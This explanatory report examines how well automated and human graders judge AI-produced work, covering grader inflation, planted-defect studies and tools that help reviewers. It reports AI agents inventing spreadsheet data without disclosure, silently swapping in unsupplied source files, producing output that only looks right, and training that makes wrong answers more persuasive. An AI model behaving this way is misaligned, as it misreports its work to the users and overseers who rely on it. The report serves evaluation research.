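An automated grader can be far too generous and still rank models well, as long as it is about equally generous to all of them. The Center for AI Safety reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between its grader's scores and the human ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. The comparison covered six models, and swapping two pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of about 0.89. The grader correctly placed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 well above the older models.

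Automated graders are less reliable at ranking models whose scores are close, because they can inflate one model's score more than another's. The Center's grader inflated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. If human graders had accepted 18 of GPT-5.5's projects instead of 15, GPT-5.5 would still have ranked behind Opus 4.8, which had 20 accepted. But with the same inflation, the automated grader would have accepted about 52 of GPT-5.5's projects, more than the 45 it accepted from Opus 4.8, and ranked GPT-5.5 first. This sort of error would not change the order of two models with a large gap between them.

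Evaluators try to limit favouritism by choosing graders from several companies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a panel for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of the three, chosen at random, decides each comparison, so any one model's favouritism affects about a third of the verdicts instead of being outvoted by the other two. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model to avoid favouring Google's Gemini, and saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came last of four. This is weak evidence, since human graders might have put Astra even further behind.

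Many newer results on GDPval's tasks come from automated graders and can't be compared with the original win rates. In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis has a panel of AI graders compare models' deliverables with one another, and fixes the scale by giving one DeepSeek model a score of 1,600. The scores therefore rank models against each other and don't directly measure whether their work matches a professional's. *BRIDGE* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to rate GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. Gemini had no human deliverable for comparison, and the researchers call its ratings "at best a proxy" for the experts' preferences.

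An automated grader can measure the absolute quality of work only if it can check the criteria and has recently been compared with experts on the kind of work it will grade. The Google DeepMind grader comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its criteria were factual and experts checked it on frontier models' work, but the accuracy of its scores depends on how many of the criteria the work meets. With the error rates above, a model that truly met 10% of the criteria would score about 16%, while one that met 77% would score almost exactly 77%.

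An automated grader's ranking of models and the level of its scores are both unreliable when the models are close in quality and the important faults are in files the grader can't inspect properly. Using a grader from the same company as one of the models adds another source of error. GDPval's grader had some of these problems when it judged OpenAI's best models.

Having humans grade only the work that an automated grader accepts could save much of the cost. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, they could have judged 88 projects instead of all 480. This would give nearly the right acceptance rates if the automated grader rarely rejects good work, which the evaluator could check by having humans grade a random sample of its rejections. But the savings shrink as models improve. Human graders accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's projects, so an automated grader that passed all the acceptable work and 12%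 of the rest would send them about 26% of its projects, compared with 18% for the other two models.

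## Whether professionals notice subtle defects in polished work

Having people recheck whatever an automated grader accepts is useful only if they notice the faults it missed. The main evaluations don't show whether they would. If a GDPval grader prefers the AI's tax memo because it is clearer and overlooks a wrong deduction, the score is the same as if the grader had checked every figure and found them all correct. The graders' written justifications and the severity ratings of GPT-5's losing work can't show how often graders miss such errors either.

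### Planting defects and counting what graders find

An evaluator can count missed faults only by knowing where they are, which is the purpose of planted defects. The evaluator might swap two digits in a spreadsheet or delete a warning from a care plan, and give the result to graders without telling them where the errors are. Then

detection rate = planted defects found / planted defects shown

A grader who objects to everything would have a perfect detection rate, so the evaluator also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that graders flag. Suppose 10 of the 100 figures in a report are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then flags 6 wrong figures and 9 correct ones, so most of the objections are mistaken.

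The original work may also contain errors, and a grader who finds one would seem to have raised a false alarm. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, avoids this problem by using two tests. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers to see how many the system would find. They also had people check the mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 published papers to see how often its objections were right.

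Using several graders helps only to the extent that they miss different defects. If three graders each miss 40% of defects independently, all three miss only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all miss the same defects, the second and third graders add nothing, and the group still misses 40%. Most real groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the graders work independently, and each misses 10% of the easy half of the defects and 70% of the hard half. Each grader still misses 40% overall, and all three miss about 17%.

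Shared blind spots also make graders look more reliable. If two graders each miss 40% of defects independently, they both find 36% and both miss 16%, so they agree on 52% of the defects. If they miss the same 40%, they agree on every defect, but together they miss 40% instead of 16%.

Blind spots like these are common among AI graders. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research on AI in science, cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. People trained in the same profession may also make overlapping errors, though to a lesser extent.

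### What physicians and technology workers missed

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated exercise. Four drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

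Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that when 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI-drafted patient messages, at least 13 missed each error. Five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

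The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, graders may miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, because more of the work they read will be sound. The experiment doesn't test this, since every physician saw the same mix of drafts. It also doesn't show how physicians would answer real patients, whom they might know well or be answering at the end of a long day.

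Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. In one part of the study, participants had 30 minutes and no AI to improve a plan for a data analysis and criticise the finished version. The analysis was about how employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers had planted eight defects:

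| Planted defect | How a reader could find it | Participants who raised it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops people who didn't use Copilot | Reading the text | 14 |
| Measures use in only one way | Reading the text | 12 |
| Compares departments but not seniority levels | Reading the text | 12 |
| Shows correlations to managers as a bar chart | Reading the text | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | Reading the text | 5 |
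| Chart's scale makes tiny differences look large | Checking the chart against the numbers | 3 |
| Text claims a data-cleaning step that the code doesn't perform | Checking the text against the code | 0 |
| Write-up never mentions that the analysis found no relationship | Checking the text against the results | 0 |

On average, participants raised 51% of the defects they could find by reading the text and 5% of those that required checking. This comparison is slightly unfair because the defects in the text appeared in both documents, so participants had two chances to raise them. In the finished analysis alone, they raised 28% of the defects in the text, which is still more than five times the rate for defects that required checking.

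Adding reviewers would not have solved the problem, since all 20 together missed two of the eight defects. If each reviewer had independently caught defects at the average rate of 34%, the chance of all 20 missing any particular one would have been less than one in a thousand. Some reviewers may have noticed a problem without thinking it worth mentioning, but this is doubtful for the last defect, since the lack of any relationship was the analysis's main result.

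Ma and colleagues classed only eight of the 20 participants as having high expertise in data science, so many were less qualified for this work than GDPval's graders were for theirs. But expertise seems to have helped only a little in the main part of the study. Participants had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a model that would predict which employees would leave the company. They were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the AI tended to make up a label from measures of how people worked, then train a model to predict that label from the same measures. The model could score over 90% accuracy while providing no evidence about who would leave.

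Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this circular flaw and didn't notice it, including four of the six experts. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Some of the others had asked the AI to check its own work, but that didn't reveal the flaw.

Participants who had reported more trust in the AI beforehand were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work did not score higher for completeness or validity. A grader's confidence may therefore be poor evidence that the grader checked the work. Ma and colleagues describe all their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, which is reasonable with 20 people from one company.

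### Human work hides errors too

Reviewers also miss most of the serious errors in work by people. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment with over 600 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The experimenters planted nine major errors in each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors, or about a third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that other trials have had similar results and that training reviewers helped little.

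A human reference deliverable may also contain errors that nobody has noticed. Missing these errors favours neither side if they are equally common in the AI's work and the human's, but if they are more common in the AI's work, missing them makes the difference look smaller. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, 20 of the AI's deliverables and 10 of the human's contain a serious error, and graders notice a third of the errors in each group. They would find about 7 in the AI's work and 3 in the human's, so the difference would appear to be only about three or four deliverables instead of 10.

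These detection rates don't apply directly to GDPval, because its graders judged work from their own occupation beside a human version and spent far longer on a first review than participants had in Ma and colleagues' study. Reviews in the Remote Labor Index were much shorter, so graders had less chance to find hidden errors.

There is little direct evidence across occupations. The best experiments cover physicians, peer reviewers, programmers and a few kinds of office worker, and there seem to be no comparable ones for accountants or lawyers. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, MIT's ratings and UpBench don't report a detection rate for planted defects. Professionals can miss serious faults in polished work, but nobody knows how often they missed them in the evaluations that produced the best-known scores.

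### Invented data in finished files

Some AI errors are harder to find than typical human slips. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared 48 professionals hired through Upwork with four AI agents on 16 tasks, recording both how they worked and what they delivered. One task was to copy information from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the researchers call trivial for a person. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file without disclosing that they were invented.

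Anyone who opened that file would see neat columns of believable numbers. The formulas could all be correct and the total could match the rows, because the agent would have added up its invented amounts accurately. A mistyped number sometimes looks odd enough to notice, but an invented one is meant to look normal, and a reader could find the error only by opening the bill.

A record of the agent's steps doesn't necessarily help reveal defects. Wang and colleagues used software to summarise what each agent had done, and found that the summaries often just repeated the instructions. In their example, the software described a step as extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries.

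Another agent had to write a report from company filings the user had supplied. When it had trouble extracting numbers from the PDFs, it used filings it found on the web instead. This may be harmless for public documents, but it could be a serious error if a client had supplied private or corrected figures. A report based on the wrong filings can have real references and correct arithmetic, so to catch the error, a reader would have to notice that the agent used the wrong files.

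Comparing the two pieces of work makes some of these errors easier to find. If the AI and the human list different amounts for the same bill in their spreadsheets, at least one is wrong, and the grader can check the bill. This works less well for a market forecast, where two competent analysts might reach different figures, so the grader could mistake an invented number for a difference in judgment.

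Training may encourage work that looks better than it is. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training language models on human approval could make their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. The study tested older models on questions and short programs, not long office projects. Wang and colleagues have since suggested that training may similarly reinforce inventing data if it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking the steps or the quality of the result, but they did not test this explanation.

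The researchers tested agents from 2025, and newer ones may invent data less often. A better method can also help. When the researchers gave an agent a description of how a person had done the task with the bills, it read the bills one at a time and got the spreadsheet right. But newer models still sometimes produce something that looks right instead of doing the work, as GPT-5.5 did with its picture of a redesigned bathroom.

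### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 a real client, the Australian government's employment department, accepted a defective report from the consulting firm Deloitte. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

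An outsider brought the problems to light. Emails and letters later released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist contacted the department on 22 August with concerns from a welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, but she had confirmed that neither existed. A third cited work also appeared not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article. According to Fortune, the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

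Deloitte told Australia's finance department in September that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but says Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the false references. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, but stood by its findings and recommendations. Fortune reports that the firm agreed to a partial refund.

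Checking whether a book exists is much easier than auditing a financial model and takes only a minute or two, but these references gave readers little reason to check. They named real scholars, a real publisher and specific page numbers, and Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles. The department had hired Deloitte for advice about a computer system, so its staff may well have read the recommendations much more closely than the footnotes.

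We can't tell from one case how often clients accept defective reports, and a case like this becomes public only if somebody finds the error. There have been other cases, though. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found that 40 of the 45 citation titles in an October 2025 KPMG report were fake, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

A study in *The Lancet* found false references in 56.9 of every 10,000 published biomedical papers, or less than 0.6%, Raconteur reports. Their frequency had risen 12-fold between 2023 and early 2026. False references are among the easiest errors to count, because anyone with a database can look for them, so other kinds of invented content could be more common.

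### What helps reviewers find faults

Opening the source files seems to matter most. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. He varied how many lines of each draft the reviewer could look up in the source:

| Look-ups allowed | Defects caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
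| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer missed errors only on lines it had not looked up. This result comes from only 25 defective drafts for each number of look-ups, and people may be less reliable even when they look. Still, it fits Ma and colleagues' finding that hardly anyone raised the defects that required checking. Evaluators could record which source files each grader opens to show whether the grader had a chance to find an invented number.

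Experienced reviewers don't always look at the underlying files. In the study of peer reviews, one scientist told Kim and colleagues that a paper's human reviewers were very good and that the AI did better only at checking the code. Several other scientists praised AI reviewers for finding problems in code.

Showing reviewers where defects are likely can help them a great deal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which people wrote executive summaries from ChatGPT output that contained gaps and mistakes. According to Fortune (2024), the participants were 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture, who had 70 hours to write two summaries. Some saw plain text, while others saw text with likely errors and omissions highlighted.

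People given plain text detected only 17% of the omissions, according to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*. Detection rose to 54% with highlighting of only likely errors and omissions, and to 48% when material that was probably correct was also highlighted. The plain-text group had the same 70 hours, so more time alone was evidently not enough. But the highlighting came from a hypothetical tool. A real one would have to find the problems itself, and its users might pay less attention to anything left unmarked.

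*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that developers who reviewed code from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review, which already listed 42% of the issues on average, also ended up with a median of 50%. They found hardly anything that wasn't on ChatGPT's list, and the researchers think the list biased them.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may reduce this effect. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on their own before seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors. A planted error would get a lower agreement rating than a sound score about 77% of the time, compared with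 50% for guessing. However, the errors were large and the raters could check them against a video they had just watched, so this was an easier test than finding one wrong figure in a long report.

AI tools may also find faults that people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Combining the systems' reports also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

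All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Accenture's professionals also had trouble with omissions until highlighting drew attention to them. This strengthens the case for giving graders a human version or a checklist.

Users can also check the work while the AI is doing it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that pauses after each important step, explains what it did and shows the formula and cells it used, so the user can correct the step before the agent continues. In a test with 16 people, users caught errors that the researchers believe they would have missed in the finished spreadsheet. This is weaker evidence than a count of planted defects, but it is plausible that a wrong assumption is easier to spot in the step where it enters than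 in a total that depends on dozens of other cells. Graders who receive only the finished file have to reconstruct those steps.
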